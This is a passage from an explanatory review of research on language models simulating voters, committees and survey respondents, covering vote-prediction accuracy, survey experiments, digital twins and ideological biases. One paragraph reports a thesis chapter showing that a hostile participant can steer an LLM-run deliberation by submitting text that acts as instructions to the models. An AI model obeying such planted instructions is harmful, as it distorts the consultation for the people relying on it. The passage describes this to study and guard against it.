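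The wording of a profile can also change a simulated member's position. Kevin Warsh, who became chair in 2026, has a record of opposing inflation but had recently argued for lower rates. The simulated Warsh was a dove who recommended a rate of 3.38% under an early version of his profile, and a centrist who recommended 3.64% under a more detailed one.

This is a reason for caution about Kazinnik and Sinclair's experiments on their committee. In one, they replaced four of the twelve members with either well-known hawks or well-known doves during a simulated period of high inflation and rising unemployment. After four meetings, the two committees' rates were 168 basis points apart. In a separate experiment, changing only the chair made almost no difference. In another, a president's public demand for a one-point cut moved the result by about 10 basis points, while private pressure on the chair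 had no effect because the other members outvoted the chair. These results are plausible, but there is no real meeting to check them against, and the 168-point gap depends on how strongly the profiles describe each member's leaning.

Votes also don't show all the disagreement on the real committee. *GPT Deciphering Fedspeak* (2024) argues that members signal dissent in meetings on purpose, to prepare for later discussions or to claim a position. *Reading the Room with AI* (2026) builds an index of "hidden dissent", which it interprets as disagreement that a consensus-minded committee keeps out of its vote. A simulation tuned to match the formal votes could get them right and still miss most of the disagreement and the reasons for it.

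### From individual votes to the outcome

Committee votes are often lopsided, which makes the outcome much easier to predict than individual members' votes. In October 2026 the Fed held rates by 10 votes to 2 (Gioino, 2026, *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms*), so a forecaster could have misjudged several members and still predicted the decision correctly. The MiniFed agents matched their real counterparts' votes as little as 37.5% of the time, yet the simulated committee got the decision right at six of eight meetings.

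A model that predicts each member of a nine-person committee correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, will predict the winning side of an 8-to-1 vote correctly about 99.5% of the time. To predict the wrong side, it would have to get at least four of the eight majority members wrong.

If the true vote is 5 to 4, one wrong prediction about a majority member makes the model miscall the outcome, unless a wrong prediction about a minority member cancels it. A model that is 90% accurate on each member has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of getting all five majority members right. Cases in which the mistakes cancel add another 12 points, so the model calls the outcome correctly about 71% of the time. It is therefore much less accurate on close votes, which people most want to predict, than on lopsided ones.

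The simulated members' errors are unlikely to be independent when a single model plays every member and reads the same data each time. In Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulation of April 2026, the five members in the middle of the committee all recommended 3.62% in every run, so all five would share any error in that figure.

The table shows what happens if the model sometimes misreads the whole proposal and gets all nine members wrong. Individual accuracy is 90% in every row. In the middle row, the model misreads 5% of proposals, and its remaining errors are independent.

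| Errors | True vote 8–1 | True vote 5–4 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 99.5% | 71% |
| About half shared | 95% | 76% |
| All shared | 90% | 90% |

Shared errors make the prediction for the lopsided vote twenty times as likely to be wrong, because the predictions for other members no longer offset a mistake. They improve the prediction for the close vote, where separate mistakes about individual members can cause the model to miss a true majority of five.

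Errors that lean in one direction are more dangerous. Suppose a proposal fails by 5 votes to 4, and the model gets every yes voter right but has an 18% chance of mistaking each no voter for a yes voter. On average, it still predicts 90% of the votes correctly. But it predicts the defeat only if it gets all five no voters right, which has a 37% chance (0.82⁵). If the proposal had passed by 5 to 4, the same model would always have predicted the outcome correctly.

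### The European Parliament

Models do lean this way in simulations of the European Parliament. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) used language models to predict 27,770 votes by 710 members on 47 proposals from 2024. Each persona included the member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European group (the alliance that party belongs to). The prompt described each proposal using the speeches that the groups' representatives gave before the vote, shuffled and with names removed. The main model was Llama 3, whose training data, according to its developer, ended before the first of these votes.

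The best set-up had a weighted F1 of 0.793, compared with 0.666 for always predicting "for". Weighted F1 counts each type of vote in proportion to how common it is, so votes in favour, which made up 77% of the total, matter most. The model predicted too many votes in favour and almost no abstentions, although 6% of the real votes were abstentions. It was most accurate for the centre-left, liberal and green groups and least accurate for those at either end of the political spectrum.

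Kreutner and colleagues suggest that the model misses abstentions partly because it isn't subject to the pressures that lead members to abstain. A member whose European group and national party disagree may abstain to avoid offending either, since the group controls influence within the parliament and the party controls who can stand at the next election. How much a missed abstention matters depends on the voting rules. For example, when a proposal needs a majority of all members, abstaining has the same effect as voting no.

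Party membership accounted for much of the predictive power. In tests with a smaller Llama model, the member's name alone scored 0.681, barely above the baseline. Adding the national party raised this to 0.722, and adding everything else raised it only to 0.728. A more demanding baseline, which the paper does not include, would therefore assume that all members vote as their group's speaker recommended. The model predicted a group's majority position correctly in 86% of cases, so in those cases anyone who had listened to the speeches might have done better.

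Kreutner and colleagues also replaced the speeches with generated speeches arguing the opposite. The score fell only from 0.772 to 0.753, though most of the predictions should have changed if they depended closely on the debate. Members of the centrist groups mostly kept their votes, while those on the far left and far right switched to "against" much more often. The model appears to have weaker information about what these members believe, so its predictions for them depend more on the prompt.

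### Other bodies that vote

The US Congress was a popular subject for vote prediction long before language models. Kreutner and colleagues report that a simulation with language-model agents has outperformed the older methods, but they consider a two-party system easier to predict than a parliament with many groups. Helm and Dassori describe an earlier study by Helm and others that built a persona of every member of Congress to predict votes on bills.

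*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* has models predict whether each of 1,260 policies on artificial intelligence passes, whom it affects and whether the effect is good or bad, using only evidence dated before the decision. These predictions are closer to what a legislator's staff would want than a vote count is, but someone has to judge which answers about effects are correct.

Unlike legislators, judges write down their reasons, which gives a model more to learn from. Seok and colleagues mention an early attempt to simulate the US Supreme Court, whose disappointing results they attribute to the weaker models of the time. The court has nine members, so the figures above apply. A model that predicts each justice's vote with about 90% accuracy would still miss more than a quarter of the 5–4 decisions if its errors were independent.

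Shareholder meetings, and online organisations whose members vote with digital tokens, usually weight votes by holdings. Suppose one investor holds 40% of the votes cast and a thousand others share the rest. If between one-sixth and five-sixths of the small holders' votes are in favour, the large investor decides the outcome. Accurately predicting that investor's vote is then more useful than accurately simulating the thousand small holders.

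## Experiments on how people react to a proposal or a change in it

The predictions so far mostly concern proposals whose text is already fixed. But people drafting a proposal can still change it, and they often want to know what effect a change would have. For example, if the town's plan to close its main street would get 46% of the vote, they might want to know whether exempting delivery vans would bring it over 50%. Comparing towns that exempted vans with towns that did not wouldn't reliably answer this causal question, because those towns probably differ in other ways too.

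A better way is a survey experiment. Researchers randomly divide participants into groups, show each group a different version of a text, and ask everyone the same question. Since only chance decides who reads which version, any difference between the groups beyond random error comes from the text. This difference is called the treatment effect:

effect = average answer with the change − average answer without it.

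Researchers can run the same experiment with synthetic respondents in each group. This is in one respect easier than predicting survey answers, because errors that are the same in every group cancel out when the groups are compared. On Verasight's zoning question, the synthetic respondents put support at 59%, but actual support was 28%. Suppose a milder law would raise real support to 31% and synthetic support to 62%. The model would overestimate support for both versions by 31 points but correctly predict the 3-point increase.

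### Seventy survey experiments

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 70 American survey experiments with nationally representative samples. The original researchers had all registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to leave out results that showed no effect. Hewitt and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical American, the text one group had read, and the survey question, and had it estimate the answer. They averaged the estimates for each group and used the difference between the averages as the predicted effect.

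Across 476 effects, the predictions correlated with the real results at 0.85 and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

This study also deals with leakage better than most replays of past votes do. Many of the experiments came out only after GPT-4's training data ended, so their results could not have been in that data. The correlation for the unpublished experiments was 0.90, so memorization doesn't explain the result.

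The version in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, has slightly different totals (469 effects and 119,330 participants) and reports much the same findings. It adds that correlations were high for well-known open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This makes the result easier to check, since a company can change or withdraw a model like GPT-4 at any time.

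The *Nature* version also includes 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once and cover 606 effects in total. The correlations were lower for these studies, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. A council choosing between versions of one proposal faces a similar comparison, so the lower correlations are probably the better guide for it.

Some of the drop may occur simply because the effects being compared are more similar. Across 70 studies on different subjects, some effects are large and others are close to zero, and distinguishing between them raises a model's correlation. The effects of several amendments to one proposal may all be fairly similar. If a model's errors stay the same size but the spread of the real effects shrinks to a third, a correlation of 0.85 falls to about 0.47.

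### Good rankings, wrong sizes

GPT-4 also overestimated the effects, by a factor of around two according to Bickley, an economist at QUT in Australia who wrote a commentary on the *Nature* paper. The correlation can be high despite this, because doubling every prediction does not change it.

That could mislead the town even though the model correctly estimates support for the closure at 46%. The council is considering four changes and will make only one.

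| Change | Real effect (points) | Predicted effect (points) | Real support | Predicted support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a year later | +1 | +2 | 47% | 48% |
| Exempt delivery vans | +1.5 | +3 | 47.5% | 49% |
| Keep the bus route | +3 | +6 | 49% | 52% |
| Run a six-month trial first | +5 | +10 | 51% | 56% |

The model's predicted effects have a correlation of 1 with the real ones, so it ranks the changes perfectly. But if the council thinks a trial is too much trouble and keeps the bus route instead, it will expect 52% support, get 49%, and lose.

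The average error on the four effects is about 2.6 points, exactly the same as for a prediction that none of the changes would make any difference. So a model that doubles every effect is very useful for choosing between changes, but its predictions need a correction before they are of any use for judging how much a change will achieve.

Halving the predictions makes them all exactly right in this example. But "around twice" is an average over many experiments, so a council can't know the right factor for its own proposal without testing at least one change on real people.

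It's not clear why the predictions are too large. One plausible reason is that real participants skim the text or already have a firm opinion, while a model processes every word of the prompt and may treat the new detail as the main point. Synthetic respondents also tend to give similar answers, so a change that affects one response may affect nearly all of them.

The overestimates matter less if the model is only helping to decide what to test. A council with ten possible amendments could have a model rank them and then test the top three on a sample of residents. The *Nature* paper assesses this kind of use, along with pilot testing and picking out published effects that need replication. According to Bickley, it also found that the model's predictions combined with human forecasts were more accurate than either alone.

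People can use the same rankings to cause harm. Bickley describes a test of whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a Covid vaccine. A model that refuses to write such posts may still help someone pick the most effective ones from an existing set.

Bickley also mentions that accuracy was broadly similar across demographic groups, though in some cases higher for white and Republican samples. This is compatible with Shor and colleagues' finding that models' survey errors were largest for Republicans. If a model underestimates Republican support for a policy by 20 points whichever version respondents read, it does badly on the survey question but still correctly predicts the difference between versions, which is what the experiment measures.

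### Combined changes and real-world experiments

Real amendments often combine several changes, and the effect of one change can depend on another or on who is reacting. Exempting vans might matter to shopkeepers only if customers can still arrive by bus, or it might win over shopkeepers and annoy parents. Researchers call this an interaction. A main effect is the average effect of one change on its own.

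Models seem to be much worse at predicting interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another, than main effects. In *Can AI replace human subjects?*, Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 act as the participants in 154 psychology experiments from leading journals, with 618 main effects and 138 interactions. *The AI interviewer* reports that GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. GPT-4's training data probably described many of these experiments, so if anything the figures are too favourable. This suggests that designers should be more cautious about predicting how people will react to a package of changes, or which group a change will win over, than about predicting how the whole public will react to a single change.

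Survey experiments also measure only what people say right after reading something. Field experiments measure behaviour in ordinary life, for example by sending different letters to different households and seeing who pays their taxes. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested whether models could predict the results of field experiments. *The AI interviewer* reports that the models were about 78% accurate on 276 field experiments in economics, and lists complex social issues among the conditions that may limit their accuracy.

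The 78% figure is encouraging but hard to interpret without a baseline. Researchers usually run a field experiment because they expect the treatment to work, and journals may be more likely to publish it if it does. Always guessing that the treatment worked as intended might therefore score quite well.

Fine-tuning on past experiments may improve predictions. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On studies entirely absent from its training data, the strongest model's predictions were 36% closer to the distribution of people's answers than before fine-tuning. Unlike fine-tuning on opinions about a particular issue, this does not require new interviews for each proposal, because the model learns how people respond to experiments in general.

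Another weakness of simulated experiments is confounding, which means that something other than the intended change differs between the groups. Suppose a council wants to know how raising a parking fee from €2 to €4 would affect support. In a real experiment, both groups live in the same town and know what it's like. A model given the €4 fee may infer that the town is larger and richer, where people are used to paying more, and so predict too small a drop in support. Describing the town in more detail should reduce the problem, though no prompt can specify everything.

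### Simulating particular people

Generic personas may be part of the reason for these errors, and digital twins built from real people's data are an obvious alternative. The most encouraging result is still the 85% score from Park and colleagues, who interviewed more than 1,000 people and built an agent from each transcript. That score is the agents' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. For example, if people repeat their answers 80% of the time and the agents match them 68% of the time, the score is 85%. This is reasonable, since an agent can't be expected to match people better than they match themselves, but the score looks much higher than the plain accuracy.

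*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) raises further doubts. Park and colleagues have not made their data public, and it is hard to know how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. Predicting someone's answer on gun control is not very impressive if they spent ten minutes of the interview talking about it. Simile, a company based on this work, has raised $100 million, so the question also matters outside academia.

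Peng and colleagues also point out that Park and colleagues calculated correlations across questions for each person, which tends to give higher figures. Suppose nearly everyone agrees that honesty is important and dislikes paying more tax. If an agent gives the average answer to each question, its answers will correlate well with almost anyone's. But its answers don't show which people are unusually willing to pay more tax, which is what a campaign would want to know.

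Peng and colleagues ran 19 studies with people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and much else. These people and their twins running on GPT-4.1 did the same new tasks, and the researchers calculated the correlation across people for each question. When the model had no personal information, the correlation between its answers and the people's was 0.08. Demographics raised it to 0.145, and the full set of answers raised it to the 0.20 already reported. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. The best other set-up they tried reached 0.23, and newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not beat that.

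The twins also predicted averages poorly. On a typical outcome, their average was 0.35 standard deviations from the real one. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is roughly as inaccurate as averaging the answers of ten real people.

Twins can rank people correctly and still get each person's answer wrong, just as a model can rank amendments correctly and get every effect wrong. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic persona might answer 3 for both, while the full twins might answer 3 and 5. Both methods are off by one point for each person, but only the full twins' answers correctly place the second person as feeling less in control.

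They then looked for patterns in the errors and found five.

The most basic one is that the twins differ too little from one another, which Peng and colleagues call insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, their answers were on average 0.175 away from those the model gave with no personal information, but 0.252 away from those of the people they were supposed to represent. Giving the model 500 of a person's answers therefore moved it a little from its default, but not far enough. The twins' answers were only 0.132 away from those of personas with only demographics. Peng and colleagues interpret this as stereotyping, in which the model relies on demographics such as age and party even when it has much more specific information about the person.

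Twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance (representation bias). A council that used twins to consult its residents would therefore get less accurate predictions for poorer and less educated residents, who may already be less likely to attend meetings.

The fourth pattern, ideological bias, matters to anyone testing a policy. The twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did. They were more willing to pay taxes for everyone's health care and more favourable to government regulation of fees and surcharges. They were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm and thought targeted advertising intruded less on their privacy. If the same bias applies to every version of a proposal, it cancels out when one compares versions, but it would still make most versions of a health tax look more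 popular than they are.

Finally, the twins were too rational and too well informed. On questions with a correct answer, they tended to get everything right. They also failed to reproduce some well-known quirks of human choice, including two in which adding a third option changes how people choose between the first two. This could matter when a council asks residents to choose between three plans for the same street.

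One of these quirks is the default effect, the tendency to stay with whatever happens if one does nothing, such as being enrolled in a pension scheme. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic published experiment but none in a newly designed one, probably because the model's training data described the classic experiment and the model reproduced the expected result. Defaults are among the most common tools of policy design, and someone who checked the model only against famous experiments would have wrongly concluded that it handles them well.

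Hewitt and colleagues' correlation of 0.85 is for average effects across experiments, where errors about individuals can cancel. Peng and colleagues' results, which look much worse, are mostly about individuals. Still, this set of twins replicated only about half of the effects found in people when its creators first tested it on experiments. Correlations were also lower on political questions and on questions where one answer was clearly more socially acceptable, and many of the reactions a policy designer wants to predict are of both kinds.

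### Policy proposals in Brazil

The Brazilian study introduced earlier, *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, is closer to what a designer needs because its participants chose between actual policies. During the 2022 presidential campaign, a website showed visitors pairs of proposals and asked which they preferred. The 67 proposals came from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. One pair was investment in clean energy, which both candidates promised, and an expansion of subsidised pharmacies, which only Lula promised. The data cover 8,719 choices by 267 participants, or about 33 each.

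The researchers turned each choice into a prompt that described the participant (age, sex, education, location and political leaning) and gave the two proposals. They fine-tuned six fairly small or old models on the choices of half the participants, then predicted the choices of the other half. They showed every pair of proposals in both orders during training, because models often favour an option based on its position in the prompt. Without fine-tuning, the models always chose the first proposal.

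Llama 2 was the most accurate and got 76.7% of choices right. GPT-3.5, Mistral and Falcon got between 69% and 71%. BERT, a much older model, got 50.8% even after fine-tuning, about what random guessing would get (50%).

The main baseline was the assumption that people always back their own side's candidate, which the researchers call the **bundle rule**. The researchers compared each of the six models with this rule for both kinds of voter and both kinds of proposal, and the model was more accurate in 21 of the 24 comparisons. For left-wing participants and Lula's proposals, for example, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model at least 80%. All three exceptions involved left-wing participants who preferred one of Bolsonaro's proposals.

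The models also got 65% to 77% right when both proposals came from the same candidate. The bundle rule can't make a prediction in those cases, so the models must have learned something besides party.

The models may have mostly learned which proposals are popular, though. Some proposals appeal to almost everyone, and the models had trained on thousands of choices between the same 67 proposals. A model could beat the bundle rule by learning how popular each proposal is, without learning much about how participants differ. A harder baseline would predict that each person chooses whichever proposal won more often in the training half.

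The second part of the study is about the group as a whole. For each proposal, the researchers calculated a win rate:

win rate = times people chose the proposal ÷ times it appeared in a pair.

They then tested how well a small sample could reproduce the win rates of all 267 participants. A random 5% sample, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in win rates. They fine-tuned a model on those 13 people and had it predict the choices of about 50 others from their demographics. Adding these predictions to the sample raised the figure to about 75%.

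This large improvement makes sense because thirteen people make about 425 choices, so each proposal appears in only about 13 pairs and its win rate is mostly noise. A model that can already roughly predict which policies Brazilians like can reduce that noise. With a 25% sample, the gain was only 7 to 10 points, and the researchers consider the method useful for samples below about 30%. They also had GPT-3.5 predict further choices, including ones involving new proposals, by people who had already made some. This helped even more, probably because a person's earlier choices are more informative than their age and education.

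These figures have several limitations. The models predicted win rates among 267 volunteers, a group that leaned left, rather than among Brazilians in general. The measure is a squared correlation, so it doesn't reflect whether the predicted win rates are too spread out or too close together. All six models were more accurate for left-wing and for university-educated participants, even after the researchers balanced the training data. Swapping the order of two proposals could still change the prediction, and in some cases a model gave the same answer in both orders less than 70% of the time. The researchers conclude that such models aren't ready to act for citizens.

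Even so, this is one of the better results for language models, because the models improved on a real sample. They did so because they were fine-tuned on real people's choices between the same kind of proposals. GPT-3.5 was less accurate when it was instead given a summary of the programme of the participant's favourite candidate.

### Parties, firms and residents

Policy designers often care less about the average citizen than about organised groups, such as the shopkeepers' association or the bus drivers' union. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis, partly addresses such groups by simulating political parties in its second chapter. Its first chapter reprints the Brazilian study with the same models and numbers.

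For each Swiss lawmaker, Gudiño-Rosero organised speeches, votes and documents from 2003 to 2023 into a network of linked facts on each topic. An agent playing that lawmaker could search this network. Agents from the same party discussed a bill and wrote a joint statement. Gudiño-Rosero compared these statements with the parties' official ones on twelve bills that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. The simulated statements often covered more of the views within the party than the official ones did, mainly for parties of the left and centre.

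That could help someone find out where a party is divided, but it doesn't predict what the party will say. Parties usually write official statements to present a single line, so a statement designed to reflect internal disagreement unsurprisingly covers more of that disagreement. A simulation that predicted the official statement correctly would have scored no better than the statement itself.

The third chapter tests how easily a hostile participant can manipulate a discussion run by language models by writing text that works as an instruction to them. Such text can amplify one view or push the group towards a different consensus. A council that fed real submissions into a simulation would have to guard against this.

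The closest test on people affected by a policy is a survey comparison. In *Evaluating Silicon Sampling*, Ma (2025) had three models predict how 6,076 people in China, Germany, Britain and the United States felt about facial recognition, on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly accept). Ma scored the predictions with a form of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. When the models were given only demographics, their scores were close to zero. In the worst case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed by an average of 1.73 points on the use of facial recognition in private settings. Answering "neither" for everyone would miss by that much only if at least 73% of people had chosen 1 or 5.

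Adding people's experiences and perceptions of facial recognition raised the best scores to between 0.40 and 0.45, which is moderate agreement. But the perceptions included whether the person found the technology useful and reliable, and anyone asking those questions could also ask, in the same questionnaire, whether the person accepts it.

Neither study, nor any of the experiments above, compares predicted replies to a consultation with real ones. Their participants were members of the public who answered set questions, or lawmakers with long public records. The evidence here for simulated firms, unions and residents' associations is therefore indirect, and a plausible simulated reply from a trade union should count as a guess about what the union will say.

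Organisations may be harder to predict than residents in some ways. A firm that would accept a new rule may still oppose it in writing, in the hope of getting a weaker one. Respondents also choose whether to reply rather than being sampled, so a simulation has to predict who will reply. But large organisations publish a lot about what they want, which gives a model more information than a resident's age and postcode.

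Testing whether a model can predict the replies to a consultation would not be very difficult. On the day a consultation opens, a ministry could record the model's predictions of which organisations will reply, which side each will take and what changes each will ask for. It could then compare these with the replies after the deadline. Past consultations would be a weaker test, because many governments publish the replies and the model may have seen them in training. The baselines should include each organisation's position in the last similar consultation.

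Ministries also sometimes revise a draft and consult again. Comparing the replies of organisations that respond both times gives a rough test of how much a particular change shifts the views of the people it was meant to win over.

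## Whose views appear in place of the group's own

A synthetic respondent gives an answer whether or not the model has good information about the group, and the wrong answers are rarely random. Suppose the town's shopkeepers are 55 to 45 against closing the main street. A model might give the majority's answer for every shopkeeper, which makes the group look unanimous. It might give the view that other people attribute to shopkeepers, for example that they care only about parking. Or it might give the same opinion for shopkeepers and everyone else, such as approval of car-free streets, because of its own training.

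These three substitutions can produce the same wrong percentage, so a bad score on a survey comparison doesn't show which one occurred. A remedy for one may not help with the others.

### The majority's answer for everyone

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's panel to nine models and compared the answers with those of 60 American groups. Some were base models, which have only learned to predict text. Others had also gone through post-training, which makes a model helpful and well behaved. One of these, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, and it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Its answers matched the most common views of liberals and moderates but left out the disagreement within those groups, a problem known as flattening.

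Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, offer an explanation. Suppose a share p of a group says no, and a model says no with probability q. The chance that the model matches a randomly chosen member is

q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p).

If p is above one half, accuracy is highest when q is 1. For the shopkeepers, a model that says no 55% of the time matches 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of them, and one that always says no matches 55%. The second model is 4.5 points more accurate, but it never gives the answer that 45% of the group gave. With more than two options, accuracy is also highest when the model always gives the most common answer.

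Li and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for this. That is plausible for post-training, but less so for the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The penalty in that stage is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. If the shopkeepers are split 55–45, predicting that split gives an average penalty of 0.69, while predicting 99–1 gives 2.08. So learning to predict text should teach a model the real split. The flattening more likely comes from post-training, or from users who take only the model's likeliest answer.

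To measure the effect, Li and colleagues divided the participants in the 2020 American National Election Studies into 395 groups by sex, race, education and religion. They gave GPT-4 and three Llama models a persona for each group and recorded the probability of each answer. On abortion, more than 95% of the real participants gave the same answer in 40% of the groups. GPT-4 and the largest Llama showed that level of agreement in 80% of the groups. On policy towards unauthorised immigrants, the share of groups with that level of agreement was 30% for the real participants and close to 100% for the three larger models.

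The real gap is probably wider, because the survey's groups averaged only about 16 people (6,475 participants in 395 groups), and small groups are more likely to be unanimous by chance. However, the two smaller Llama models had no more near-unanimous groups on abortion than the survey did, though their answers still varied less overall.

Flattening a group's views can raise a model's measured accuracy. On abortion, GPT-4's answers had a 49% chance of matching a real participant from the same group. Reproducing the real split of answers in every group would have scored 44%, while always giving each group's most common answer would have scored 56%. A company that reports how often its synthetic respondents match real people is therefore using a score that rises as less common answers disappear.

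Flattening also makes the overall result depend on how finely one divides the population, whereas in a real survey the subgroups always add up to the same total. Suppose 60% of the town's voters own a car and split 55 to 45 against the closure, while the other 40% are 90 to 10 in favour. Real support is 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 90 = 63%. A model that gives the most likely answer for "a resident" predicts 100% support. If one asks it about car owners and others separately, it predicts 40% support and a defeat for the closure. Li and colleagues saw a reversal like this in GPT-4. With simple personas, its main answer was that abortion should always be a woman's choice. When the personas included religion, its main answer was that the law should allow abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life.

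### An outsider's view for the group's own

People outside a group write much of the text that mentions it. A blind person writing about immigration usually has no reason to mention being blind, so a model has little chance to learn that the author is blind. Text that does contain the words "blind person" may well be by someone who can see. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested whether models asked to speak as a member of a group sound more like its members or like outsiders imitating them.

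The researchers asked 3,200 Americans across 16 identities a set of open-ended questions. Some answered as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models, including GPT-4, answered the same questions 100 times for each identity. The researchers then used six similarity measures to test whether each model's answers were closer to those of the group's own members or to those of people imagining them.

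On political questions, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. When asked about immigration, one model answering as a person with impaired vision wrote that it could not "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border". The counts are weaker evidence than 48 separate tests would be, because the six measures all use the same answers. The models also date from 2023. The effect disappeared on narrower tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive.

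The same study found flattening in nearly every comparison. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only about three of the five answer categories in 100 attempts. Flattening also appeared in a model trained on examples with the moralising answers removed, so post-training that teaches a model caution is not the only cause.

*Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) measures how much a model relies on the group's label even when it also has some of the person's own survey answers. Eleven open models received eight of a real person's answers along with a demographic profile, and predicted the person's other answers. The researchers then shuffled the profiles, so that a rich person's answers might appear with a poor person's profile.

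In the real survey, people with incomes above $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely to own stocks or funds outside a retirement account than people earning $30,000 to $50,000. After the income labels were shuffled, the typical model's predictions differed by 51 points between people labelled with those two incomes, but by 2 points between people who really had them. Each person's eight answers should have given the model some idea of who was rich. A simple statistical model trained on the same survey also followed the labels, but it made more use of people's own answers.

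The labels worked fairly well for people's circumstances, such as debts and savings. With the correct profiles, the typical model reproduced 76% of the real group differences in circumstances but only 22% of those in attitudes. The statistical model reproduced 92% and 77%. The language models also reversed some differences. For example, Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for ensuring an adequate income in retirement, but seven of the eleven models showed atheists as more likely to say so.

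This experiment shows that a synthetic respondent can reproduce a well-known group difference without representing the person it was built from, so checking that Democrats and Republicans differ in the expected direction is a weak test. The labels did worst on attitudes, and reactions to a proposal are mostly attitudes. The experiment can't show whether what a model associates with a label comes from outsiders or from the group itself.

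### The model's opinions for the group's

Post-training also changes which opinions a model expresses when nobody tells it whom to imitate. Santurkar and colleagues scored the similarity between a model's answers and a group's from 0 to 1. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.774 with liberals and 0.772 with very conservative people. The post-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 and 0.661 with the same groups, so the drop was about twice as large for very conservative people. The two models may differ in more than their post-training. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group usually improved the match, but by similar amounts for all groups, so the differences between groups remained.

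In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) examined whether models reflect their developers' politics by comparing 19 models from companies around the world. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, then gave each description back to the model in a new conversation and asked how its writer probably felt about the person. Asking for descriptions is closer to ordinary use than giving a political questionnaire.

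American models answering in English gave more favourable assessments of Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models were more favourable to many Soviet, Russian, North Korean and Chinese leaders. American models also differed from each other. Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with equality and the environment, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and central authority.

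The study cannot establish all that its title suggests. Buyl and colleagues write that they did not try to identify the causes, because most companies disclose too little about how they build their models. How warmly a model writes about someone in a biography is also quite different from how it answers when asked to respond as a shopkeeper. Still, the results show that switching models can change the opinions a user gets, as it did with the Swiss referendums.

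A model may resemble its developer because the developer wanted it to. Teuken, a European model in the study, was explicitly designed to reflect European values. The resemblance can also arise unintentionally, because a company tends to hire the raters who judge its model's answers from the people it can easily reach. Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's post-trained models leaned towards the views of educated, liberal people, who were much like the raters the company had described in a paper. Almost none of those raters were over 65, and older people were among the groups that all nine models matched poorly. Santurkar and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the raters were the cause, since OpenAI has not published who rated its commercial models.

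Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, show experimentally that a model can come to favour one group's views without anyone intending it. They took questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They then trained base models on mixtures of the two groups' answers, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. When the models answered directly, they exaggerated the imbalance on the questions covered in training. If 70% of the examples came from one group, more than 70% of the model's answers sided with that group. On questions outside the training data, the models still shifted towards the group that had supplied more of the examples, but by less.

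A developer that unknowingly collected slightly more opinions from one side could end up with a model that leans noticeably toward that side. When Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on a leaning model's answers, the smaller models picked up the lean, even from material with no explicit opinion questions.

Even training data unrelated to politics may change a model's political opinions. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), researchers trained models to prefer sports teams from either the American South or the coasts. Some of the models' political opinions changed, though not in a clear partisan direction. The changes may be partly noise, since the trained models were also less coherent.

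The increase in neutral answers after post-training is more likely to be intentional. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) finds that the share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% in the base model to 22.1% in the post-trained version for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. The paper suggests that developers may be aiming for political neutrality. Neutrality is sensible in a chatbot but harmful in a synthetic respondent, because a real shopkeeper facing a street closure is seldom neutral.

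The evidence doesn't support applying the same correction for post-training to every model. *It's the humans, not the data* (Bladon, 2026) traces models' geopolitical bias to post-training and finds that the prompt's language amplifies it. But *Whose Norms?* (2026), which tests whether models favour cultural norms or personal preferences, finds that post-training moved Llama towards preferences but DeepSeek and Mistral towards norms. A pollster would have to measure each model's lean separately, and again after each update.

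### Too different or too alike?

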